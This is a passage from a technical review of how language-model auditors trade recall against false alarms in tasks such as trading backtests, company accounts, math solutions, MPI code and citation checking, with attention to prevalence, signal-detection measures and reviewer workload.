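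Newer models still do this, even with more information. In *SBVUL*, Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues (2026) let models search a program's other files before judging a function, then had them check each suspected flaw in a second step. Claude Opus 5.5, at the highest effort tested, flagged 94% of 200 vulnerable functions and 54% of the repaired versions. It judged both versions correctly in 42% of pairs, compared with 33.8% for the best earlier method the paper cites.

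Some of the flags on repaired functions may be correct, because a function may still have other flaws after a known one is repaired. Pinzger and colleagues also applied a more lenient rule, which counts a flag on a repaired function as false only if it describes the flaw that the repair removed. Opus 5.5 got 75.5% of pairs right under this rule, so most of its flags on repaired functions did not describe the removed flaw. Researchers who write their own items have more control over what the clean ones contain.

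### Trading backtests

The 48 pairs of backtests by Ulesov and colleagues cover eight types of flaw, with six flawed items for each. Every strategy is written both as a prose description and as code. DeepSeek V4 Flash, their main auditor, judged both versions under three prompts. The open prompt asks for flaws without listing the types, the closed prompt lists them, and the clean-aware prompt adds that clean strategies are common. Three other models judged only the code, bringing the total to 1,440 audits. In the table, accuracy is calculated from the counts, and each row covers 48 flawed and 48 clean items.

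| Prompt | Form | Recall | FPR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | prose | 81.2% | 37.5% | 71.9% |
| Open | code | 72.9% | 93.8% | 39.6% |
| Closed | prose | 100% | 2.1% | 99.0% |
| Closed | code | 100% | 20.8% | 89.6% |
| Clean-aware | prose | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Clean-aware | code | 100% | 0% | 100% |

With open prompts on code, the auditor flagged 35 of the 48 flawed strategies, a recall of almost three quarters. It also flagged 45 of the 48 clean ones, which recall doesn't measure, so its verdicts were less accurate overall than coin tosses. Most false positives in the study named the wrong type of flaw and pointed at a legitimate safeguard. In one, the auditor reported unrealistic trading costs and cited a line that charged 0.1% on each trade. In another, it reported that information was leaking between the training and test periods, and cited code that prevented them from overlapping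 and left a 21-day gap between them.

The closed and clean-aware prompts have the same recall, but on code the closed prompt led to 10 false alarms and the clean-aware prompt to none. Recall alone would not show this difference. The warning that clean strategies are common does not seem to have lowered recall, though this test could hardly have shown a drop. Once the auditor had the list of flaw types, it caught all 48 flaws, which suggests that none was hard enough for a slightly more reluctant auditor to miss.

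Recall under the open prompt also depended on the mix of flaws. The auditor found all 12 look-ahead errors, counting prose and code separately, but only 1 of 12 cases in which the researcher had prepared the data using the full sample. Its recall on a benchmark made up of these two flaws could therefore range from 8% to 100%, depending on the share of each. Recall barely varied with the designers' difficulty ratings. On code, the auditor found 12 of the 16 obvious flaws, 11 of the 16 moderate ones and 12 of the 16 subtle ones.

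The next table compares the four models on code with the clean-aware prompt.

| Model | Recall | FPR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 87.5% | 0% | 93.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100% | 16.7% | 91.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 79.2% | 60.4% |

Three models tie for first place on recall and Gemini comes last, but Gemini comes second on accuracy. It missed 6 of the 48 flaws and raised no false alarms, whereas GPT-4.1 mini caught every flaw and raised 8 false alarms. Gemini is therefore more accurate than GPT-4.1 mini even though half the items are flawed, and GPT-4.1 mini would overtake it only if more than 57% were flawed.

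Which of the two is better to use depends on how bad a missed flaw is compared with a false alarm, and on how common flaws are. In the half-flawed test set, GPT-4.1 mini is the better choice if a missed flaw is more than about 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm, and many firms would surely say it is. If only 1% of backtests were flawed and the recall and false-positive rates stayed the same, a missed flaw would have to be more than about 132 times as bad for GPT-4.1 mini to be the better choice.

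The role assigned in the prompt also affected false alarms more than recall. With the clean-aware prompt on code, DeepSeek V4 Flash in the role of "auditor" flagged no clean strategies. It flagged one as a "quant reviewer", five as a "skeptical reviewer" and six as a "risk manager". It caught all 48 flaws in every role except risk manager, where it missed two. These differences are only a few items, but they would matter to a team whose submissions are nearly all clean.

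Filtering flags by the auditor's stated confidence would not have solved the problem. Among the 281 audits with the highest confidence, 35% of the verdicts on clean strategies were false alarms. Correct flags also didn't always come with useful advice. In the best condition on code, DeepSeek identified the right lines for all 48 flaws but recommended an unsuitable fix for six.

The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they appear. Ulesov and colleagues found 0 false alarms in 48 clean cases, but their 95% interval for the false-positive rate extends to 7.4%. If 1% of backtests were flawed, an auditor with that rate would wrongly flag about seven clean ones for every flawed one it caught. The strategies are all synthetic variations on a fixed set of templates, each audit is a single model call, and the team did not complete a planned comparison with human reviewers.

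A shortcut may also remain in the pairs. A simple rule-based detector had a recall of 25% on the code and flagged every clean control, because the clean controls contain phrases describing safeguards. Taken at face value, this means that reversing the detector's verdicts would give a recall of 75% with no false positives. The safeguards' wording would then separate most flawed items from their partners without any understanding of the strategy. Ulesov and colleagues did not test whether the models used this shortcut, and under the open prompt the safeguards clearly misled DeepSeek instead.

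### Company accounts

*FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) tests whether auditors can tell if a company's financial statements are numerically consistent. The statements come from annual reports that 43 large American companies filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Each company's statements appear in one clean version and up to 46 flawed versions with one altered figure each. One type of injected error changes net income in the income statement so that it no longer matches the cash flow statement. Others break a sum within one statement or a link to the previous year's figures. Most changes are between 0.5% and 20% of the original figure.

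The corpus has 1,985 items, but the models judged a sample of 105, with 43 clean statements and 62 flawed ones. Panda had removed three flawed items from this sample because the altered figure didn't appear in the text the models received. All the models got a checklist of accounting relationships and an instruction to ignore small rounding differences. A conventional program that checks 15 relationships served as a baseline.

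| Auditor | Recall | FPR | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Rule-based checker | 51.6% | 0% | 71.4% | 0.68 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 93.5% | 74.4% | 65.7% | 0.76 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% | 61.9% | 0.61 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95.3% | 61.0% | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98.4% | 95.3% | 60.0% | 0.74 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.1% | 51.2% | 59.0% | 0.66 |
| Seven runs that flagged everything | 100% | 100% | 59.0% | 0.74 |
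| Llama 4 Scout | 87.1% | 83.7% | 58.1% | 0.71 |

The seven runs that flagged all 105 statements came from MiniMax M2.5, DeepSeek V3.2, two Claude models (Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) and three GPT models (5.2, 5.4 and 5.5). Their verdicts contain no information about which statements are flawed, but their recall is 100%, the same as that of Claude Sonnet 4, which got every verdict right. GPT-4.1 also has a recall of 100%, but it gave the wrong verdict on 41 clean statements.

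Accuracy alone separates Claude Sonnet 4 from the other 13 runs but doesn't show most of the differences among them. Those 13 runs all have an accuracy between 58% and 66%, although their recall ranges from 50% to 100% and their FPR from 21% to 100%. Llama 4 Maverick has the same accuracy as the runs that flagged everything, even though it passed about half the clean statements. F1 doesn't solve this problem, because the runs that flagged everything score higher on it than both Maverick and the rule-based checker.

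On this sample, the rule-based checker is 12 points more accurate than flagging everything. On the full corpus it is 44 points less accurate, even though its recall and FPR are almost the same.

| | Sample of 105 | Full corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed statements | 62 (59.0%) | 1,942 (97.8%) |
| Clean statements | 43 | 43 |
| Errors missed by the rule-based checker | 30 | 916 |
| Accuracy of the rule-based checker | 71.4% | 53.8% |
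| Accuracy of flagging everything | 59.0% | 97.8% |

This is because the corpus contains many flawed versions of each company's accounts but only one clean version. Flagging everything produces 43 wrong verdicts in either set, one for each clean statement. The checker never flags a clean statement, so its wrong verdicts are all missed errors, which rise from 30 to 916 as flawed statements are added. A checker with about 52% recall and no false positives is more accurate than flagging everything only if fewer than about two thirds of the statements are flawed.

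This is the accuracy paradox with the classes reversed. At a prevalence of 1%, flagging everything would give an accuracy of 1%, and the checker's accuracy would be 99.5% if its recall and FPR stayed the same. Panda therefore reports recall, precision and the FPR, and also provides a set with 43 clean and 43 flawed statements.

Panda constructed the clean statements so that the checker's 15 relationships hold exactly, deriving some missing figures from others. The checker's FPR of 0% therefore doesn't measure its FPR on real accounts. When he extended the checker to 30 relationships, its recall rose to 100%, but it also flagged every clean statement.

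### Why models flagged clean accounts

The extended checker flagged clean accounts because the simplified statements leave out many lines of a full report. The totals still include those lines, so the visible ones often don't add up to the total. In Cisco's clean statement, cash, receivables and inventory add up to $18.2 billion, but total current assets are $35.0 billion because they include $16.8 billion of assets that the statement doesn't list.

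GPT-4.1 made the same mistake. Panda read the model's explanations for all 41 clean statements it had flagged, and found that in 39 of them the discrepancy was real but harmless. For Amazon, the model subtracted tax from income before tax, got $60.9 billion, and flagged the statement because it reported net income of $77.7 billion. The difference came from income that the statement didn't show separately. A calculator would not have helped, because the model's arithmetic was correct. The model passed only the statements of UPS and Berkshire Hathaway, whose visible lines happened to add up approximately.

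The prompt probably encouraged this, because its checklist has the auditor check whether cash, receivables and inventory equal total current assets, which is false for many companies with correct accounts. Panda wrote another prompt with a warning not to assume that the visible lines are complete, but did not test it. MiniMax M2.5 flagged every clean statement even under prompts without the checklist, so the checklist can't be the whole explanation for that model. The other models were not tested without the checklist.

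The missing lines also make it hard to interpret the models' recall. The flawed versions of a company's accounts leave out the same lines as the clean one, so a model can flag them all for the same mistaken reason and still get credit for finding the injected errors. Requiring the auditor to give the right reason, as the test of replaced standards does, would show how often this happened.

Panda cautions against reading the results as a ranking of models, because they come from one prompt and one way of presenting the statements. The models also ran through different services, some with different settings. Claude Sonnet 4's recall fell from 100% to 79.0% when Panda rounded the injected figures to match the rest of the statement. The results do show that an auditor's FPR can depend on task details that have little to do with the injected errors.

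The false-positive rate also depends on what researchers count as clean. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) injected structural errors into 112 diagrams of written arguments and asked Gemini 3.7 Flash to review them. It caught between 93% and 100% of each type of error in all three attempts. It also made 261 objections to the original diagrams, but 218 concerned labels that the researchers had filled in mechanically, and most of these objections were correct. Bąba and Chudziak therefore counted only objections to parts that human annotators had checked, which left 11 diagrams wrongly flagged, a rate of 9.8%.

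The model wrongly flagged diagrams containing exceptions more than twice as often as those without, because it treated a statement that blocks an argument as one that supports it. As with the safeguards in the backtests, a clean control without exceptions would have given a lower FPR. The model also changed its verdict on 6.2% of the original diagrams when given the same input again. Panda and Ulesov and colleagues each made only one call per item, so their results can't show how many verdicts would have changed on a second call.

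## Experiments that change how readily an auditor flags

A new prompt or workflow that cuts an auditor's false alarms may have improved the auditor's discrimination (*d′*), or it may only have raised the threshold for flagging (the criterion), which will also make the auditor miss more errors. Researchers can't tell which from the FPR alone, so they also need to measure recall.

### An earlier audit and repair

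In some automated pipelines, the model that checks a piece of work also repairs it. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, tested whether checking and repairing one piece changes how a model judges the next. They used step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems from the ProcessBench benchmark: 929 that human annotators had found correct and 929 labelled as incorrect, with the same mix of sources in each group.

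Three open-weight models judged solutions with and without an earlier exchange in the context. In that exchange, the model had audited a different solution and then responded to a request to correct it. The request to judge the current solution was identical in both conditions, so its wording and answer format can't explain the results. Each model gave eight verdicts per solution, sampled with some randomness, because a single fixed verdict would hide a change of a few points in how readily the model flags an item.

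The table shows the results with the main wording of the request. The last four rows follow from the recall and FPR above them.

| | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Ministral-3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, without → with the exchange | 90.8% → 90.5% | 90.1% → 88.5% | 96.9% → 95.7% |
| FPR, without → with the exchange | 18.5% → 15.7% | 23.2% → 19.7% | 69.1% → 62.6% |
| Change in criterion | +0.06 | +0.10 | +0.16 |
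| Change in *d′* | +0.09 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Change in accuracy at 50% prevalence | +1.25 points | +0.95 points | +2.65 points |
| Change in accuracy at 1% prevalence | +2.8 points | +3.4 points | +6.4 points |

After the exchange, all three models caught slightly fewer errors and raised fewer false alarms, and their accuracy rose at both prevalences. At 1% prevalence, the drop in recall alone lowers accuracy by less than 0.02 points. For overall accuracy to fall, the share of flawed solutions would have to exceed about 69% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 84% for Ministral and 90% for Qwen3.6-27B.

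This would be a good trade for most users. Among 10,000 solutions with 100 errors, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B would raise about 350 fewer false alarms and miss one or two more errors. The trade would be bad only if a missed error were more than about 217 times as bad as a false alarm. At a prevalence of 50%, that threshold would be only 2.2 times.

Mazaheri and Mazaheri repeated the comparison with five wordings of the request, which gave 15 combinations of model and wording. The criterion rose in all 15, and the rise remained significant in 13 after they corrected for the number of tests. The change in *d′* was not significant in any of the 15. They conclude that the exchange moved the threshold without a detectable gain in discrimination. But the standard error for *d′* was twice as large, so a change in *d′* had to be twice as big to reach significance. The estimated change in *d′* was positive in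 13 of the 15 combinations, so discrimination may still have improved slightly.

A threshold change can also improve balanced accuracy even if discrimination stays the same. Under the bell-curve model, balanced accuracy is highest when the criterion is zero, and all three models started below zero, so they were biased towards flagging. On Ministral, the change in criterion alone would account for about 2.3 of the 2.65 points gained at 50% prevalence. On Qwen3.6-27B, it would account for only about 0.3 of the 1.25 points, and the rest would come from a rise in *d′* that may be due to chance.

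The gain also depends on the false alarms being real mistakes by the auditor. One of the two researchers read 50 of Ministral's false alarms and judged that 41 were wrong and eight were defensible on a very strict reading of the solution. The last one seemed to be a real error that the annotators had missed. In one false alarm, Ministral described a multiplication as correct but flagged the step anyway because of its units. No second person checked these judgements.

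### What caused the shift

To test whether any earlier exchange would have the same effect, Mazaheri and Mazaheri replaced the audit with a task of the same length, in which the model restated a mathematics problem in its own words. Compared with this filler, the audit and repair lowered the false-positive rate (FPR) by 4.0, 3.6 and 8.8 points on the three models. The FPR fell in all 15 combinations, by between 2.8 and 11.5 points. On Qwen3.6-27B, the filler raised the FPR by 1.6 points, so the comparison with no context understates the audit's effect on that model.

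On Ministral, a preceding exchange in which the model reported an error lowered the FPR by 5.6 points more than an ordinary exchange did, and the result held for all five wordings. Earlier research had found that a model's judgements drift towards the tone of the preceding conversation, so the exchange should have made Ministral flag more. The other two models don't provide a clear test. On Qwen3.6-27B, for example, 37 of the 50 supposed repairs still ended by declaring the solution correct.

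Mazaheri and Mazaheri don't name a mechanism because, when they tested the verdict, the repair request and the content of the repair separately, different parts of the exchange mattered for different models.

They had also excluded two Gemma models before the main experiment because prompts to be lenient or strict barely changed these models' false-positive rates (FPRs). On one of them, Gemma-4-31B, the exchange raised the FPR by 1.6 points compared with the filler, and the 95% interval did not include zero. The result therefore applies to models that respond to such prompts, and the exchange could raise the FPR of a pipeline built on one that does not.

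In the main experiment, the models answered without step-by-step reasoning. Turning reasoning on lowered the two Qwen models' FPR to about 6% even without the exchange, a much larger change than the exchange had caused. With reasoning on, the exchange still raised the criterion on both models, and *d′* stayed almost the same. Balanced accuracy did not improve, probably because the models were no longer flagging far too much. At 1% prevalence, accuracy would still go up, because the models still flagged fewer clean solutions with the exchange.

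### A more sceptical prompt

An instruction in the prompt can move the threshold much further. *Harnessing MPI mutations for AI error detection* (Auville, de Oliveira Castro and colleagues, 2026) tested auditors on programs that use the Message Passing Interface (MPI), a standard for exchanging data between the processors of a supercomputer. It compared prompts on MPI-BugBench, a set of about 2,000 short artificial programs, each either correct or containing a labelled error.

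Claude Sonnet 4.5 first judged the programs under a simple prompt that asked whether the code was correct or contained an error. It flagged more than half of the correct programs. Auville and colleagues then wrote a prompt that told the model to assume the code was correct unless it had irrefutable evidence of an error. They made the same change to a prompt that asked about only one type of error, an invalid parameter, such as a negative number where MPI requires a process number. For that question, a program with only other types of error counts as clean.

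| | Any error, simple prompt | Any error, sceptical prompt | Invalid parameter, simple prompt | Invalid parameter, sceptical prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 97.7% | 75.1% | 93.6% | 87.0% |
| FPR | 54.8% | 4.8% | 18.1% | 4.3% |
| Prevalence in the test | 80.9% | 80.9% | 24.6% | 24.6% |
| Accuracy in the test | 87.6% | 79.0% | 84.8% | 93.6% |
| Accuracy at 1% prevalence | 45.7% | 95.0% | 82.0% | 95.6% |
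| Criterion | −1.06 | 0.49 | −0.31 | 0.30 |
| *d′* | 1.87 | 2.34 | 2.43 | 2.84 |

The sceptical prompt lowered both recall and the FPR on both questions. Accuracy fell by 8.6 points for errors of any kind but rose by 8.8 points for invalid parameters, because the two differ in prevalence. The paper's counts by error type add up to 1,592 flawed programs out of 1,968, or 80.9%, and calculating prevalence from the published rates gives almost the same figure. Only 484 programs, or 24.6%, had an invalid parameter. On either question, the sceptical prompt is more accurate when fewer than about 68% of the programs contain the error being checked for.

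At a prevalence of 1%, the sceptical prompt for errors of any kind would therefore be about 49 points more accurate than the simple one, whereas in the original test it was 8.6 points less accurate. In 10,000 programs with 100 errors, it would miss about 23 more errors and raise 4,950 fewer false alarms. In the original test, flagging every program would have been right 80.9% of the time, which is less accurate than the simple prompt but more accurate than the sceptical one, at 79.0%. At a prevalence of 1%, flagging nothing would be right 99% of the time, which is more accurate than either prompt.

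Recall for invalid parameters fell by 6.6 points, although Auville and colleagues describe the result as "a clear improvement across all metrics". The auditor missed 13% of these errors instead of 6.4%, about twice as many, which a reader could not tell from the rise in accuracy alone.

The criterion rose sharply on both questions, so much of the change was in the threshold. Discrimination seems to have improved too. On the question about errors of any kind, an unchanged *d′* would have given a recall of about 58% at an FPR of 4.8%, but recall was 75%. This calculation assumes that the evidence varies equally widely for flawed and clean programs. If it varied about 1.35 times as widely for flawed ones, a change in threshold alone could produce both pairs of recall and FPR. On the question about invalid parameters, it would have to vary about twice as widely, so a real improvement is more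 likely.

The new prompts did more than urge scepticism, which may explain the improvement. Auville and colleagues had another model draft them from the benchmark's definitions of the errors and programs whose error types the model had often confused, then adjusted the drafts by hand. They tested the prompts on the same benchmark, so some of the gain may not carry over to other programs. They ran each LLM test only once because of the cost.

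Because recall fell, they combined the prompts in a pipeline. A permissive "manager" looks for any sign of an error, sceptical "specialists" check each suspicion, and a "judge" settles disagreements. The pipeline is mainly meant to name the type of error, which it did correctly for 73.9% of the programs, counting "correct" as a type. It was less impressive at detecting errors in general, with a recall of 87.6% and an FPR of 39.6%. Using the simple prompt on a random 70% of programs and the sceptical prompt on the rest would give about the same FPR and a recall of about 91%.

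### Asking for explanations and fixes

Jin and Chen found that models usually flagged more programs when asked to explain their verdicts and suggest fixes, which developers often request in the hope of making an auditor more careful. They compared three prompts, which asked for a verdict alone, a verdict with an explanation, and a verdict with an explanation and a fix. They used the same 164 tasks from HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, with one correct and one buggy program for each. The table gives GPT-4o's results with errors as the positive class.

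| GPT-4o on HumanEval | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 97.6% | 100% | 100% |
| FPR | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Accuracy at 50% prevalence | 85.7% | 70.7% | 63.4% |
| Accuracy at 1% prevalence | 74.0% | 42.1% | 27.5% |

With the longest prompt, GPT-4o caught the four buggy programs it had missed, but it also rejected 77 more correct ones. Half the programs in the test were buggy, and there were about 19 extra false alarms for each extra bug caught. If 1% were buggy and the rates stayed the same, that figure would be about 1,900.

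A lower threshold alone could explain these figures. If the auditor discriminated as well as it did under the shortest prompt but flagged 73.2% of correct programs, it would catch more than 99.9% of buggy ones and probably miss none of the 164. The test could therefore hardly show whether asking for a fix also improved discrimination.

Other models reacted less strongly. When giving only a verdict, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same recall (97.6%) and FPR (26.2%) as GPT-4o, but asking it for an explanation and a fix raised its recall to 99.4% and its FPR to only 36.0%. Asking Mistral Small 3.1 for an explanation lowered its recall from 93.3% to 85.4% and its FPR from 35.9% to 31.1%. Asking it for a fix as well raised both above their original levels.

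In at least one case, the auditor got worse at distinguishing buggy programs from correct ones. On QuixBugs, a set of short algorithms with known bugs, Llama 3.1 8B flagged 72.5% of the buggy programs and 52.5% of the correct ones when it gave only a verdict. With the longest prompt, it flagged correct programs more often than buggy ones (77.5% versus 70.0%).

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting correct code. In 48% of them, the stated reason was a fault in the program's logic, often without an example that would show it. In 14%, it was a requirement that the task did not contain. The reason was rarely style or speed.

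In the mathematics experiment, a repair made models flag less, which seems to conflict with these results, but that repair was already complete and concerned a different item. Jin and Chen asked models to fix the program under review in the same answer as the verdict. Mazaheri and Mazaheri point out that asking for a fix also changes the format of the answer, which may have its own effect.

A separate experiment tested the effect of expecting a repair by adding a sentence about what the model or another model would have to do after the audit. On the two Qwen models, *d′* changed significantly in 13 of these comparisons and fell in all 13. Qwen3.6-27B also flagged correct solutions more often, by about three percentage points, when it would have to repair only the solutions it flagged than when it would have to repair all of them. A person trying to avoid work would presumably flag fewer solutions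 when only the flagged ones needed repair.

### Differences between models

Models given the same prompt can also have very different thresholds. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) compared two LLM judges on injected faults in mathematical formulations of planning problems. One, based on Qwen, had a recall of 87.1% and an FPR of 53.3%. The other, a smaller model trained on the output of DeepSeek R1, had a recall of 43.2% and an FPR of 1.7%. The Qwen judge had the higher F1 (0.82 against 0.60) because most of the items contained a fault. The smaller model had the higher Youden's J (0.42 against 0.34), and at a prevalence of 1% its accuracy would be about 98%, compared with about 47% for the Qwen judge.

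In 2024, more capable models seemed to flag errors less readily. In *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) had experts label 900 answers by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. They called the set ReaLMistake because it contained errors these two models had made, not injected ones. They then asked 12 models which answers contained errors. Models that users had rated more highly in an online ranking had higher precision and lower recall.

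GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B flagged errors at very different rates when checking GPT-4's answers to a fact-checking task, where 62.9% of the answers contained an error. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 found only 6.8% of the errors but raised no false alarms. Llama 2 70B found 83.2%, but only 62.4% of its flags were correct, which is no better than flagging at random. Llama's accuracy was still higher, at about 58% compared with about 41% for GPT-4. If only 1% of the answers contained an error and each model's recall and FPR stayed the same, Llama's accuracy would be about 16% and GPT-4's about 99%.

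Small changes to the prompt changed recall substantially in some of the 12 models. On average, recall was 17 points higher when the prompt asked for errors than when it asked whether the answer was valid. Listing "error" as the first option raised average recall by 16 or 27 points, depending on the wording. These changes had little effect on the strongest models, whose recall stayed low.

No later study seems to have repeated this comparison across weaker and stronger models, but strong models flagged too much in several later tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged more than half of the correct MPI programs under the simple prompt, and in Panda's test of company accounts, recent Claude and GPT models flagged every clean statement. These studies used different tasks and prompts, so they don't prove that newer models generally have lower thresholds for flagging, but they make it unsafe to assume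 that a more capable auditor will raise few false alarms.

### Prevalence and the auditor's behaviour

The figures for 1% prevalence in this section assume that the auditor's recall and FPR stay the same when errors become rarer. Adding clean items to a test doesn't change either ratio by itself, but if seeing mostly clean items makes the auditor flag less readily, both will fall.

People do behave like this, which is why they miss more targets when targets are rare. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) drew attention to the problem in tasks such as looking for knives in luggage or tumours in mammograms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that training doesn't prevent the effect, which researchers have also found in radiologists and airport screeners.

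Caruso and colleagues found across many studies that the change is mostly in the threshold. In *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, prevalence accounted for 88% of the variance in the criterion and 10% of the variance in *d′*, measured by partial eta squared, which leaves out variance due to the experiment's other factors. Attempts to help people find rare targets may also just move the threshold back. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one of seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues later tried made people find more rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. That remedy was short bursts of trials in which targets were common and people were told whether they had been right.

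Psychologists' explanations for why people miss rare targets don't transfer easily to language models. Fleck and Mitroff argued in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) that people get used to answering quickly when targets are rare, and that letting them correct their last answer greatly reduces the misses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues instead blame lapses of attention. A language model that judges each item in a separate call has no access to its earlier answers or the other items, so they can't affect its verdict. Prevalence can change a model's behaviour only if the model has information about it, for example from its training, its instructions or other items in its context.

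Instructions can change how readily an auditor flags. Before their main experiment, Mazaheri and Mazaheri tried a prompt saying that errors were very rare in solutions of this kind. It lowered the FPR by 13.9 points on Ministral and 4.1 points on Qwen3.6-27B, but the fall of 1.8 points on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was not statistically significant. The same sentence warned that reviewers get more criticism for false alarms than for misses, so it is unclear how much of the reduction was due to the claim about prevalence. Ulesov and colleagues tested the effect of such a claim more cleanly by telling their auditor that clean strategies are common, but it was already catching every flaw.

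Other items in the context can also change verdicts. *Judged in Company* (2026) examined models that judge several items in one prompt. Randomly regrouping the same items changed between 11% and 22% of the verdicts but had little effect on accuracy. The paper uses a simple model to show how this could happen. If the other items in a group cause a small share of the variation in scores, the loss of discrimination is proportional to that share, but the number of changed verdicts is proportional to its square root, which is much larger (10% for a share of 1%).

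In that comparison, the share of flawed items differed between groups only by chance. No published experiment seems to have deliberately varied this share and measured the effect on an LLM auditor's recall and FPR. An experiment could do this by placing the same flawed items in groups where half the items are flawed and in groups where almost all are clean.

The effect could be large. Suppose an auditor has a recall of 90% and an FPR of 10% on a test where half the items are flawed, and then adjusts its threshold to be as accurate as possible at a prevalence of 1%. Under the bell-curve model, its recall would fall to about 30% and its FPR to about 0.1%, while its accuracy would rise from 90% to 99.2%. Until someone runs such an experiment, a firm that has tested an auditor on single items in separate calls should also use it on one document per call, since putting many documents into one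 prompt could change its threshold.

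## Auditors where errors are rare

Errors were much more common in the tests described so far than they usually are in practice. The tests' figures for 1% prevalence are projections that apply a test's recall and FPR to a different mix of items. Researchers also observe auditors in use, by running them on real documents and checking what they flag.

### Citation checkers

Language models sometimes invent references, and some of these have ended up in published papers. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tests tools that look for invented references. Its benchmark has 2,526 references, 1,036 valid and 1,490 flawed. The valid ones come mostly from machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. The team made most of the flawed ones by altering real references, for example by swapping the authors or changing a word in the title.

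The main results cover 1,119 of the references, 54.2% of which are flawed. The table compares four checkers. The first only tests whether a reference's DOI (a publication's permanent identifier) leads anywhere. The other three are language models that judged each reference without looking anything up. Kim and colleagues projected the precision at 2% prevalence, while the accuracy figures and the precision in the test follow from recall and the FPR.

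| | DOI-only lookup | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Never-flag baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 21.8% | 47.6% | 91.6% | 91.1% | 0% |
| FPR | 4.3% | 5.0% | 16.1% | 70.2% | 0% |
| Accuracy in the test | 55.7% | 69.3% | 88.1% | 63.0% | 45.8% |
| Accuracy at 2% prevalence | 94.2% | 94.1% | 84.1% | 31.0% | 98.0% |
| Precision in the test | 85.7% | 91.8% | 87.0% | 60.5% | undefined |
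| Precision at 2% prevalence | 9.4% | 16.3% | 10.4% | 2.6% | undefined |

In the test, Sonnet is 32 percentage points more accurate than the DOI lookup. When only 2% of references are flawed, Sonnet is 10 points less accurate, even though it misses 8% of the flawed references and the lookup misses 78%. The lookup is more accurate whenever fewer than about 14.5% of references are flawed.

When 2% of items contain errors, the DOI lookup is the most accurate of the four checkers, but it is never the best choice, however bad a missed error is compared with a false alarm. If a miss is less than about 5 times as bad as a false alarm, it is best to flag nothing. Gemini is best from about 5 to about 12 times, Sonnet is best from about 12 to about 490 times, and above that it is best to flag everything.

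### How many flags reviewers must check

Somebody has to check every flag, so precision largely determines whether people can use an auditor. It depends on prevalence and on the ratio of recall to the FPR:

precision / (1 − precision) = *p* / (1 − *p*) × recall / FPR

At a prevalence of 2%, there are 49 valid references for each flawed one, so a checker's recall must be 49 times its FPR for half of its flags to be correct. The ratio of recall to FPR is 9.5 for Gemini, 5.7 for Sonnet, 5.1 for the DOI lookup and 1.3 for DeepSeek. A checker with a higher ratio has higher precision at every prevalence, so the half-flawed test set ranks the four correctly by precision, but their precision on it is far higher than it would be in use.

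Kim and colleagues conclude that the FPR mostly determines whether a checker can be deployed. The ratio is a better guide, as they also note, because the DOI lookup has the lowest FPR of the four checkers but lower precision than Sonnet. Precision also leaves out the errors a checker misses, so the next table includes them for a hypothetical set of 10,000 references, 200 of them flawed.

| | DOI-only lookup | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
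|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags to check | 465 | 585 | 1,761 | 7,062 |
| Flawed references found | 44 | 95 | 183 | 182 |
| Flawed references missed | 156 | 105 | 17 | 18 |
| Flags per flawed reference found | 10.7 | 6.1 | 9.6 | 38.8 |

Replacing Gemini with Sonnet would find 88 more flawed references but require 1,176 more checks, or about 13 for each additional find. At three minutes per check, each additional find would take 40 minutes. Kim and colleagues recommend a checker with a low FPR when reviewers have little time, and one with high recall when a miss is much worse than a false alarm. Their example of a high-recall checker is DeepSeek-V3.2, but Sonnet has slightly higher recall and less than a quarter of the false alarms, so on these figures there is no reason to choose DeepSeek.

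The workload looks worse when counted per paper, the unit that a conference accepts or rejects. Suppose each paper has 50 references, all valid, and false flags are independent. Gemini's FPR of 5% would then produce an average of 2.5 false flags per paper, and 92% of papers would get at least one. For 95% of papers to get no false flags, the FPR per reference would have to be about 0.1%.

The 2% prevalence is an assumption, and the true figure may be much lower. Kim and colleagues cite a GPTZero audit that found about 100 invented citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2025. At 50 references per paper, that is about 0.04% of references, though the audit may have missed some. At that prevalence, only about one Gemini flag in 250 would be correct. Kim and colleagues also measured the prevalence in real submissions and could not distinguish it from zero.

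At least one conference has used such a checker. According to Kim and colleagues, the organisers of ICLR 2026 screened submissions automatically, rejected papers with confirmed fabrications, and reported a significant false-positive rate. Kim and colleagues don't give the rate, so their account can't be used to test the projections.

### Database lookups

Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.1 do up to five lookups per reference in publication databases, and gave Sonnet 4.6 access to their own reference-checking program. Both models caught more errors than when they relied on memory, but also raised more false alarms. The figures for Sonnet alone differ from those above because they come from an earlier run, in May 2026. That run is the right comparison for Sonnet with the program.

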